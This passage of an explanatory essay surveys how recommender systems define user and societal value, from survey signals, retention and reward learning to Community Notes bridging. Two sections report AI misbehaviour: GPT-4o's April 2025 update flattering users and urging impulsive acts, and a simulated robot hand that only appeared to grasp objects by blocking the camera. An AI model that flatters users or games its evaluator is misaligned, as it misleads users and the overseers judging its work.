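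Loneliness also increased, by 0.34 SD. The researchers suggest that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives, because users learn from them what their friends and political allies care about and whom they are fighting. In support of this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised around topics. Most of the hidden partisan posts came from the user's own side. This fits the Twitter audit, in which users who could pick their own tweets kept the attacks on their opponents.

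One working paper is not enough to conclude that toxic posts protect mental health. Its study covered 664 people, fewer than half of those who enrolled, although dropout rates were similar with and without the filter. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had a larger sample, the ranker that moved toxic posts down did not change well-being. However, users could still see those posts if they scrolled far enough, and the study used a different questionnaire, so both results could be right.

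If the Warwick result holds up, the filter, like feed B, makes things worse for the person who has it, and any benefit goes to others, such as potential victims of hate crimes. A company that judged its feed by its own users' mental health would leave the toxic posts in. The researchers estimate the cost at about $158 per person over the six weeks, but they don't estimate the benefit to others, so their figure can't show whether a filter is worthwhile. They suggest putting a warning label on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers.

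### What 0.03 standard deviations means

For one person, a change of 0.03 SD is imperceptible. If polarization follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a ranker will be less polarized than a randomly chosen person without one about 50.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the ranker had no effect.

A small average shift can still involve many people across a country. If all 200 million adults in a country became less polarized by 0.027 SD, the number more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall from about 4.55 million to 4.27 million. That reduction of 280,000 would matter if those are the people most likely to threaten an election official. But the calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally. The same average shift could occur if mild partisans became milder while the most hostile people stayed as they are, and the experiment found no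 fall in support for violence.

Stray and colleagues also compare the 1.5-point effect with the growth of the thermometer gap in the United States, which has averaged about 0.6 points a year for four decades. At that rate, 1.5 points is equivalent to two and a half years of growth. The comparison helps convey the size of the effect, but it doesn't imply that feeds caused the growth.

One-off attempts to reduce polarization, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce it by 5.4 points on average, but the effects wear off. A ranker can keep having an effect for as long as it runs. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary calls the effects of a change in ranking permanent and potentially compounding. However, the final survey took place in January 2025, after the rankers had run for about three to four months, so it can't show what happens after years of use or after a ranker stops. Piccardi and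 colleagues found an effect of roughly this size after one week, which gives no sign that the effect grows over time, though their ranker was different.

### What a browser extension cannot show

These extensions worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. More than half of the participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes on the three sites. The rankers therefore changed only a small part of what many participants saw, and they might have larger effects on phones. The participants were also unusual. About 255,000 people started the screening survey, but fewer than 10,000 went on to keep the extension for a week, and most of those were Democrats.

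An extension also leaves other people's feeds unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect a ranker to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopts it, because people who are less polarized share posts that are less polarizing, which their friends then see. That is plausible, but platform-wide effects are hard to predict. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed for all users of a platform and found that retweets fell on average but rose in about a third of the months.

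How publishers would respond is the largest unknown, since they won't adapt to a browser extension as they did to Facebook's 2018 formula. Stray and colleagues hope that journalists and politicians would respond to a bridging ranker by being more constructive. Some might, but others would look for whatever the classifier wrongly scores as constructive. The team had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and if a large platform had used it to rank posts, people would have learned to write at length.

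*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to extension experiments by Piccardi and colleagues, calls experiments run on the platform itself the gold standard. These can work on phones, but an ordinary A/B test would still miss most of the effects on friends and publishers. The company could instead change the feed for everyone in some towns and compare them with other towns. Friends would then mostly have the same ranker, and local newspapers and politicians would have a reason to adapt to it. Such a test would find the 3-point gain in the imaginary town, but in real towns it would have to detect a change of a few hundredths of a standard deviation. It would need a great many towns to do so, because local scandals, factory closures and elections also affect how people feel about each other.

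## Specifying what is good for the user

A company would have to study whole towns to measure how a feed affects trust, but it can find out whether a user liked a video by asking her. It must still rank thousands of videos she hasn't watched, for hundreds of millions of people who seldom answer questions. A recommender system therefore needs some definition of good, as well as rules for removing what is clearly bad. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a rule against false news gives no guidance on which true news to show.

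### Predicting survey answers

Many platforms occasionally show a question next to a post or video, such as "Is this post worth your time?" A model learns to predict the answers from what the company knows about the item and the user, much as other models predict likes. It can then estimate how any user would answer about any post or video, including users who never respond. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that five of the seven already used such surveys. YouTube has publicly described how it uses the predictions to rank videos.

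A simple way to use the predicted chance of a good rating is to multiply it by expected watch time. If a user would watch a video for 10 minutes and has a 0.3 chance of giving it a good rating, it scores 10 × 0.3 = 3.0. If she would watch another for 6 minutes and has a 0.7 chance of giving it a good rating, it scores 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 and ranks higher, although it would rank lower on watch time alone.

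The predictions are weak. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. If predictions and answers both followed bell curves, the model would pick the item with the better answer from a random pair about 56 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Some of the error probably comes from the answers, which vary with mood. A small advantage also adds up over billions of recommendations. But several platforms found that the same model's performance varied with the material, such as cats or politics, so its mistakes don't simply average out.

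Answers also depend on the wording. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different responses. "Worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that it barely separates decent posts from excellent ones, and YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook had already decided which posts were bad and used the survey as a more popular reason to demote them.

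A further problem is non-response bias. The company can choose at random whom to ask, but it can't control who answers. Suppose 1,000 people see a question about a gossip video that 600 of them enjoyed and 400 regretted. If 5 per cent of those who enjoyed it answer, but only 1 per cent of those who regretted it, the company receives 30 good ratings and 4 bad ones, or 88 per cent good. A documentary that 70 per cent of viewers enjoyed, and whose viewers all answer at the same rate, gets 70 per cent and looks worse. Statisticians can correct for this by giving extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply. This works if response rates differ by something the company records, such as age or country. Here they depend on what people thought of the video, which is what the company was trying to find out.

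Surveys can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term user retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether such models correlate with retention.

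A viewer can also truthfully rate a video as good and still wish she had gone to bed. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) considers a similar problem with outings, where a restaurant may be excellent but not worth the drive. Under one of the paper's rules, the system recommends a place only if the benefit is likely enough to cover the cost of the trip, and otherwise it can recommend nothing. Uğurel and Yabe tested their rules on simulated travellers whose preferences they knew. A feed could apply the same rule to the user's time instead of petrol, but somebody would have to estimate what else she might have done with that time.

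### Treating value as a hidden quantity

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence directly, so they infer it from answers on a test. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) infer the value of a recommendation from the user's behaviour in a similar way. Their model assumes that each recommendation either has value to the user or doesn't, and that this affects how likely she is to click, reply and so on. To infer value from these behaviours, they need one behaviour whose meaning they are willing to assume, which they call an anchor. They applied the method to Twitter's notifications and chose the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

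Some invented numbers show how an anchor works. Suppose people press the button on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value and never on the others. If they press it on 0.5 per cent of the notifications whose links they followed, then a quarter of those notifications had no value to them:

P(value, given that she followed the link) = 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

Nobody had to decide how much a link click should count.

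Clicks on the notification are harder to interpret, because people often click to find out what it is before they dismiss it. Suppose they press the button on 1.4 per cent of the notifications they have clicked. The same calculation gives 1 − 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.30, which would make clicking a sign of dislike. But if people who click on a worthless notification then press the button 4 per cent of the time, the answer is 1 − 1.4 ÷ 4 = 0.65. Milli and colleagues met this problem when an early version of their model gave a click a value of 0.316, below the 0.5 they had assumed for notifications overall. The results were more plausible once they allowed for people clicking or opening a notification before pressing the button.

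| What the user did | Estimated probability that she valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it in the app | 0.652 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.685 |
| Watched the video | 0.772 |
| Followed the link | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.932 |

The model can also account for combinations of signals, which a ranking score with one fixed weight per action can't do. A long stretch of activity in the app is good evidence of value if the notification brought the user there (0.906), but much weaker evidence if she was already in the app when she clicked (0.641).

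The main check on these figures was whether they looked sensible. The 16,000 comments on BuzzFeed's post about white people cast doubt on the value of 0.932 for replies, and Milli and colleagues themselves note that people may reply because they are angry. To estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value, they assumed that no randomly chosen notification had any value, but that half of those chosen by Twitter's existing algorithm did. The existing algorithm therefore helped to define the value that was supposed to replace its objective. They warn that if a company has been optimising for clicks, this step can count extra clicks as extra value. They recommend comparing the model's estimates with survey answers, which would be a good test, but they don't report doing so.

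There is better evidence that negative feedback makes a useful anchor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Even so, adding predicted dislikes to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. But users have a reason to abuse a button that affects other people's feeds. Twitter users have reported tweets to help a cause or their own account, and some platforms now cap how much such signals count.

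### Waiting to see who comes back

A company can wait to see whether the user returns, rather than interpret each action. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou that learns to shorten the time between sessions. Like Tencent's system, it chooses new weights for the ranking score at each request. Cai and colleagues compare the problem to Go, where it is also hard to trace the final result back to individual moves. The comparison is fair as a description of the learning problem, but winning is the whole aim of Go, while a return visit is only a sign that the user may have liked what she saw.

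The time between visits is also a noisy signal, since people come back sooner at weekends or when something is in the news. The system therefore divides the actual gap by a predicted one. If it expects a user back in ten hours and they return after five, the ratio is 0.5, and lower is better. It learns separate policies for frequent and infrequent users so that frequent users don't dominate the training. Because return visits arrive slowly, Cai and colleagues also reward watch time and interactions directly, which keeps ordinary engagement in the objective.

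Cai and colleagues compared the system with a standard method of searching for good weights. After about 100 days, people opened the app 0.45 per cent more often than under the standard method, and the number of daily users was 0.2 per cent higher. They say that retention reflects satisfaction, but they did not measure satisfaction separately.

People can return for bad reasons as well as good ones. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to tell the reasons apart by their timing. They borrow the impulsive and forward-looking selves from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and assume that an impulse to return fades quickly while the effect of a useful session lasts. Each past session adds to the rate at which the user visits. After s days, the addition is

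a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s).

Here a₁ is the number of extra visits the session triggers through impulse, and a₂ is the number it triggers through usefulness. The two effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, with b₁ larger than b₂.

Suppose a session of gossip has a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0, and a session of repair guides has a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.5. Each eventually leads to half an extra visit. If b₁ is 1 per day and b₂ is 0.1 per day, 95 per cent of the gossip's effect arrives within three days, compared with 26 per cent of the repair guides'. A company that counted return visits for only three days would credit the gossip with nearly four times as many extra visits as the repair guides.

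Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a company could separate the two effects using records of what people saw and when they came back, as long as people behave as the model assumes. They tested this on simulated users. The model leaves out long-term addiction, a serious gap because a habit of many years also fades slowly. A woman who opens the app at every bus stop without thinking, or because her running club posts its timetable there, would look like someone who finds it useful. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) gives a different account of long-term use, which assumes that interest declines during a session. Even a company that cares only about engagement would then have a reason to suggest a pause.

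Retention can still reveal problems that short tests miss. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist to show advertisements. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than others. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, which would have led to the wrong decision in both cases.

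Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures increase retention. They are well placed to know, but much of the public evidence comes from leaked documents and companies' own accounts, and a company has less reason to publicise a quality measure that drove people away. More recent results from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were mixed, with two of its rankers raising use of X but lowering use of Facebook. Ranking by engagement also increases retention. Several platforms have kept some users on largely chronological feeds for months or years, and those users come back substantially less than users with ranked feeds. The ranked feeds also include quality measures, so the whole difference can't be attributed to engagement.

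### Learning a reward from comparisons

People who can't put a number on an experience can often say which of two they preferred. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to use such choices to train a reward model, the kind of learned reward that Leike and colleagues propose for tasks without a score. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. The model assigns a number to each step, and R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips. The method assumes that

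P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the totals are 2 and 1, the person should pick the first clip 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's actual choices. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

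The reward can only be as good as the person's view of what happened. In another of the team's tests, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it.

A feed could learn in the same way from people who compare two evenings on the app. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to a short-video platform, using pairs of user histories that were each 100 requests long. In tests on logged data, the system scored between 21 and 55 per cent higher than the best of seven other learning methods, depending on the goal. A script made all 20,000 comparisons, although the paper's subtitle refers to "human preferences". The script chose whichever history showed larger gains in session length, visit frequency, or both, so the system was still trained for engagement, though indirectly.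 Even so, the result suggests that comparisons can teach a recommender a long-term goal without anyone writing a reward for every step.

Xue and colleagues suggest that crowd workers could make the comparisons. A worker who doesn't know the user could easily see that she had started to use the app more, but would have trouble telling whether she was glad about it. The user could report that herself, at least for the evenings on the app that she remembers.

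The formula also puts every experience on a single scale, which is a problem when a company pools different people's answers. The majority preferences of Ann, Ben and Cara, for example, formed a cycle from local news to comedy to politics and back to local news. The reward model that best fits their choices gives all three topics the same reward, so it would predict a 50 per cent chance of either topic being chosen in every comparison, although two of the three people agree on each one.

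### Instructions in plain words

A user could also write what she wants, such as "less arguing and more about my town". *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes a method for controlling recommender systems through requests in ordinary language. One way to do this is for a language model to judge how well each post fits the request, and for the company to add this judgement to the ranking score. Suppose a quarrel scores 0.62 for predicted engagement and 0.1 for fit, while a report on the town council scores 0.30 and 0.9. If fit has a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.67 and 0.75, so the council report ranks higher. Running a large language model on thousands of posts for every request would be slow and expensive, but the company can train a smaller model to imitate its judgements.

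The company still chooses the weight. If it set the weight at 0.1, the quarrel would score higher, by 0.63 to 0.39, and the user might not realise that her request had made no difference. Asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out how much control they have. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked.

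Most people may never write a request. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few per cent of users on most platforms use controls other than following an account. When Meta let people hide the number of likes, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. This suggests that for most users the default matters far more than the available controls. Writing a request takes more effort than changing a setting, as some workshop participants pointed out, although it also lets people ask for things that no settings menu contains.

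People also have trouble saying what they need. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer it. In the paper's example, a student has ChatGPT do her homework because she is overcommitted, although she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that only repeats what she does will do more of her homework, but one that understands her motive might set aside time for her to study. The program observes the user's activity on their computer, groups observations that seem to share a motive or to conflict, and repeats the process on the results to reach more general conclusions.

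In a trial with 12 people, each observed for at least four days, the resulting agent was significantly better at addressing participants' underlying needs than one without these inferences, and about as useful for the immediate task. People rated its insights as much deeper than those of an earlier system (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3), but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). The agent was a personal assistant, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that feeds could use the same approach. Such a feed would again infer what people want from what they do, and a company that watched everything on their screens would know a lot about how to tempt them as well as how to help them.

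Even a clear and sincere request may not settle what the system should do. Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender that can infer an eating disorder should refuse a user's request for dieting videos. Refusing would overrule the user about her own feed, but showing her the videos may harm her health. A language model can apply either policy, but its designers have to choose one.

### Thumbs-up for GPT-4o

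Pressing a thumbs-up button is a more deliberate sign of approval than a click, which can be accidental or impulsive. But a system that learns from this kind of approval can become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more so. It flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

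OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

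Giving more weight to a user's thumbs-up could make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose someone asks about a plan to quit his job and sell candles. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and has a 0.3 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and has a 0.7 chance. The total is the primary score plus the chance of a thumbs-up multiplied by its weight. With a weight of 0.5, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.85. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer does, 1.2 to 1.1. The user's ratings may be sincere in both cases.

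Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because its metrics included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval used to train the model.

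OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but it did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

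The Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not test for it, so the written goal had little effect when the metrics were good. OpenAI said it would add such tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are favourable. It still described user ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

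## Specifying what is good for a society

A platform that wants its feed to support honest debate or an informed public must turn that goal into something a machine can measure across millions of posts, just as OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy as well as a written rule against it. The platform also has to decide whose idea of a good society to use. A user can judge whether an evening on the app was good for her, but nobody has the same authority to judge the feed's effect on everyone else.

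### Values engineering

In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe a practice they call values engineering. Large platforms usually start from a problem or a value and write a definition of it. People then label examples, and a classifier learns from the labels to estimate how well a new post fits the definition. Engineers can add the classifier's output to the ranking score, demote the posts it flags, or prioritize product changes that improve the overall figure.

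In an early case, recommender systems that maximised clicks rewarded clickbait, headlines that promised more than the article delivered. Yahoo and Facebook responded by counting how long readers stayed on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. Later, Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. The classifiers worked better than the hand-made measures. Stray and colleagues attribute this to more human feedback and a more flexible model.

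Twitter's attempt to measure "healthy conversation" was more ambitious. One version of the goal had four parts: shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity. Engineers again built a prototype from human labels, but these labels are harder to get right than labels for clickbait. Most people can recognise clickbait once they have read the article, but two honest readers of a quarrel may disagree about who was receptive.

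Stray and colleagues criticise the practice of fixing problems with feeds one at a time, often after they have become widespread. Each problem needs its own research, data and model, which can take years, and solving it may create another that is harder to measure. For example, a company that replaces clicks with time spent in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction. Designers also tend to fix the problems that they and their friends notice, and to define them according to their own moral views. Designers have seldom involved users or anyone else the feed affects.

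### One post, several readings

Asking more people to label posts does not remove the disagreement. For *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had 1,079 Americans rate posts from X for the 19 basic values on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, which includes tradition, humility and achievement. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging other people.

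Even after raters had been trained and had taken a screening test, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings was 0.201 across 5,211 posts, where 1 would mean that they put the 19 values in the same order. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because most ratings are zero and a small change to one of them can reshuffle the order. Comparisons between correlations are therefore more informative than the 0.201 itself. GPT-4o agreed with people less (0.165) than they agreed with each other. A version of GPT-4o trained on posts whose raters had mostly agreed did better (0.294), and a model that also used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions did best (0.334).

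The usual practice is to average the labels and treat disagreement as error. Epstein and colleagues argue that different readings can be equally valid and that a classifier should learn each person's reading. That seems right for a user who has asked for more humility in her feed, since she presumably has her own idea of humility in mind. A personal classifier is less suitable for protecting other people. If the users who kept attacks on their opponents in the Twitter audit don't regard those attacks as hostile, a classifier that learned their reading of "hostile" would let the attacks through, and the people under attack would have no say.

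### Approval from both sides

Bridging favors items that people approve of despite their disagreements. Suppose a feed's users fall into two groups of equal size. A clip of a fiery speech is approved of by 90% of one group and 20% of the other, while a flood warning is approved of by 50% of each. Ranking by average approval puts the speech first (55% to 50%), but ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates puts the flood warning first (50% to 20%).

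The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. At first a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large or well-organised faction could push its own notes through. On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with a statistical model, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*. For each rater and note, it predicts

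rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's general approval + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint),

where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. If the rater's and the note's have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ, it lowers it. Nobody tells the model what anyone's politics are. It starts with a table of who rated what and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. The viewpoint term accounts for support that comes from people liking notes on their own side, and the general-approval term for support beyond that. A note appears to the public if its general approval reaches 0.40.

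In this example with invented approval rates, the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and raters have a viewpoint of +1 on side A and −1 on side B. A partisan note has an approval rate of 0.9 on side A (0.3 + 0.25 + 0.35) and 0.2 on side B (0.3 + 0.25 − 0.35), so its general approval is 0.25.

| | Partisan note | Widely accepted note |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on side A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
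| Approval on side B | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Helpful ratings if 95% of raters are from side A | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Old rule (84% needed) | Shown | Not shown |
| General approval | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| New rule (0.40 needed) | Not shown | Shown |

Under the old rule, side A could get its note shown by turning up in large numbers. In the new model, extra raters from side A only make the estimate of side A's opinion more precise. (The real system has much sparser data, and it penalises large general-approval terms more heavily than large viewpoint terms, so it attributes support to viewpoint when it can't tell which is responsible.)

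In this example, general approval is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the baseline. Ranking by it differs from ranking by the lower rate, and would still put the speech slightly ahead of the flood warning. The threshold is what requires support from both sides. A note needs an average approval of 0.7 to reach 0.40, and since neither side's approval can exceed 1, the less favourable side must approve at a rate of at least 0.4.

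### What happened on Community Notes

In survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, all of them Twitter employees, people with different political views found notes selected by the new model more helpful than those selected by the old rule. Once the model was running on Twitter, people who saw the notes it selected were significantly less likely to reshare the posts those notes were attached to.

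The change may have affected contributors too. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 0.320 to 0.390. People disagreed more often but were less divided into two camps. The researchers suggest that negativity rose because new contributors must build up a record of ratings that match the eventual verdict before they can write notes, and it is quicker to spot a flaw in a note than to check that its sources support it.

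Twitter put up a banner telling contributors that the majority no longer decided, which gave them a reason to change their behaviour. But everyone got the new rule at the same time, and Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that other changes on the platform could have contributed. It is also unclear whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators gave later notes a higher average score than earlier ones (28.8 against 15.5), but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference was not statistically significant.

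Requiring broad agreement means that most notes never appear. Only about 13 per cent of posts with at least one note have a note that the public can see, and it arrives on average 26 hours after the post. Reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours, so if reposting keeps halving at that rate, 95 per cent of it is over by the time an average note appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that visible notes can also disappear, because the system keeps reassessing them as new ratings come in.

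### Objections to bridging

Critics worry that bridging favours bland posts. Ranking by the lower approval rate would put the flood warning, with 0.5 in both groups, above a documentary with 0.95 in one group and 0.45 in the other, even though the documentary is much more popular in one group and only slightly less popular in the other. Multiplying the two rates instead can fix this, giving the documentary 0.43, the flood warning 0.25 and the speech 0.18. A company can also use bridging as one consideration among several, as some rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did when they moved bridging posts up an ordinary feed.

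False balance is harder to fix. If one side believes something false, a note correcting it may score 0.95 with one group and 0.15 with the other, and bridging treats the second group's rejection as a reason not to show it. Defenders can reply that misleading notes face the same test, so a false claim popular on one side won't get a note endorsing it either. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some fields. This evidence supports the view that the notes people see are fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't help with the missing ones. Polarising posts appear less likely to get a note that enough people accept, so readers often see no note on the subjects where people disagree most.

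Bridging also depends on which groups it tries to bridge. Community Notes infers viewpoints from ratings instead of using an official list of groups, but it can only bridge divides that its model represents. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X gives each contributor a single viewpoint number "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. If people split over a war along different lines than they do over abortion, one number can't describe both splits. A note could then win approval from left and right while dividing people in a way the model doesn't record.

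Outsiders can at least investigate such problems on X, which publishes both the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the algorithm and reproduced 99.7 per cent of the notes' official statuses. Meta has a similar bridging programme, and TikTok has its own notes programme, but neither company had released its algorithm or data, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions.

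Community Notes decides which notes to attach to posts. It doesn't decide the order of the posts, which X still ranks by predicted engagement.

### Fixing the mix

A company can also leave the engagement score as it is and restrict the mix of content that the feed may show. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a simple way to do this for news, which they call NAILS. It starts from a model's estimate of how likely a reader is to click on each article and multiplies this by

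target share of the article's category ÷ current share of that category.

Suppose sport gets 40 per cent of predicted clicks and politics 10 per cent, and the editors want 20 per cent for each. The system halves the click prediction for every sports article and doubles it for every politics article. For a keen football fan, a match report might start at 0.30 and a story about the budget at 0.05. These become 0.15 and 0.10, so the match report stays on top. For a reader who starts at 0.20 and 0.08, the results are 0.10 and 0.16, and the budget story moves ahead. The mix changes mainly for readers with no strong preference, and the company doesn't have to retrain its model. Another setting controls how far the ranking moves from the original towards the adjusted one.

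Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS with two targets on past clicks from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. The first target was the mix of categories among the articles editors had made available. Moving towards it slightly improved the system's predictions of what people clicked, so there seems to have been no trade-off between this value and accuracy. The second target gave every category an equal share, and it generally made predictions worse. Nobody has reported a test on live readers, who might respond differently to a new mix.

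The results also show that a balanced total doesn't guarantee a balanced feed for each person. Across all readers combined, NAILS's recommendations matched the editorial mix more closely than those of CaliRec, an older method that adjusts each reader's list separately. But individual readers' top tens remained far from that mix. Their average KL divergence from it fell only from 3.80 to 3.42 with the version of NAILS that always picks the highest-scoring articles, while CaliRec reduced it to 0.50. If half the readers see only sport and the other half only politics, the total is balanced, which may satisfy an editor but does little for someone who hopes citizens will have some knowledge in common.

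NAILS takes the target mix of categories as given. Kruse and colleagues have in mind a publisher with a mission, whose editors already choose what goes on the front page and take responsibility for it. A social platform has no editor whose judgement its users have accepted, and its posts don't come with reliable categories. A story about a minister's divorce could be politics or gossip, and whoever posts it would want it placed in whichever category is short of material. A fixed mix, like any ranking, also implies how many clicks are worth giving up for more politics, and whoever sets the target has made that choice, knowingly or not.

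### Who gets a say

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), by Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, recommends finding out how a system affects everyone with a stake in it. Its example is a hypothetical music service. Listeners want to enjoy themselves and perhaps broaden their taste. Artists want an audience, and songwriters earn royalties although the system never recommends them by name. A concert venue gains or loses when local people discover a band. The service itself may earn more by promoting stars, at the expense of little-known musicians.

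A company can measure these effects without adding them to the objective, which makes the measures less vulnerable to Goodhart's law. But standard datasets contain almost nothing about anyone except the people receiving recommendations, and practitioners have told researchers that they have little freedom to consult widely, even when they want to. Burke and colleagues add that platforms already take other parties' interests into account but are reluctant to discuss it. Even a company that measured everything would have to decide how to weigh listeners' interests against musicians', and the theorems of Harsanyi and Arrow suggest that it couldn't derive those weights from the data.

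Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, want the people affected to help make such decisions. In the usual process, designers have an idea, try it on old data and run an A/B test. Users take part mainly by reacting to the result, and the designers choose which reactions to count. Under co-design, users and creators would help choose the goals and judge whether the system meets them. The approach comes from participatory design, which grew out of Scandinavian trade unions' efforts to give workers influence over computers in the workplace. It is therefore meant to give people power as well as collect their views, so a focus group whose advice the company may ignore would not be enough.

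Stray and colleagues describe a working example from a volunteer food delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities, such as how to trade efficiency against fairness. The models then voted on their behalf using a Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every option ranked below it. The new system distributed food better, and participants considered it fairer. (The Borda count escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up his independence condition, since adding a third option can change the order of the other two.)

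A food charity has a few kinds of participant, who broadly agree on what the service is for. A platform with a billion users could invite a random sample of them to represent the rest, but it would also need to include people who never use the platform. The company would still decide what to ask them and whether to act on their answers. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that the field has few examples of how to build a wide range of values into a recommender.

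### Thick models of value

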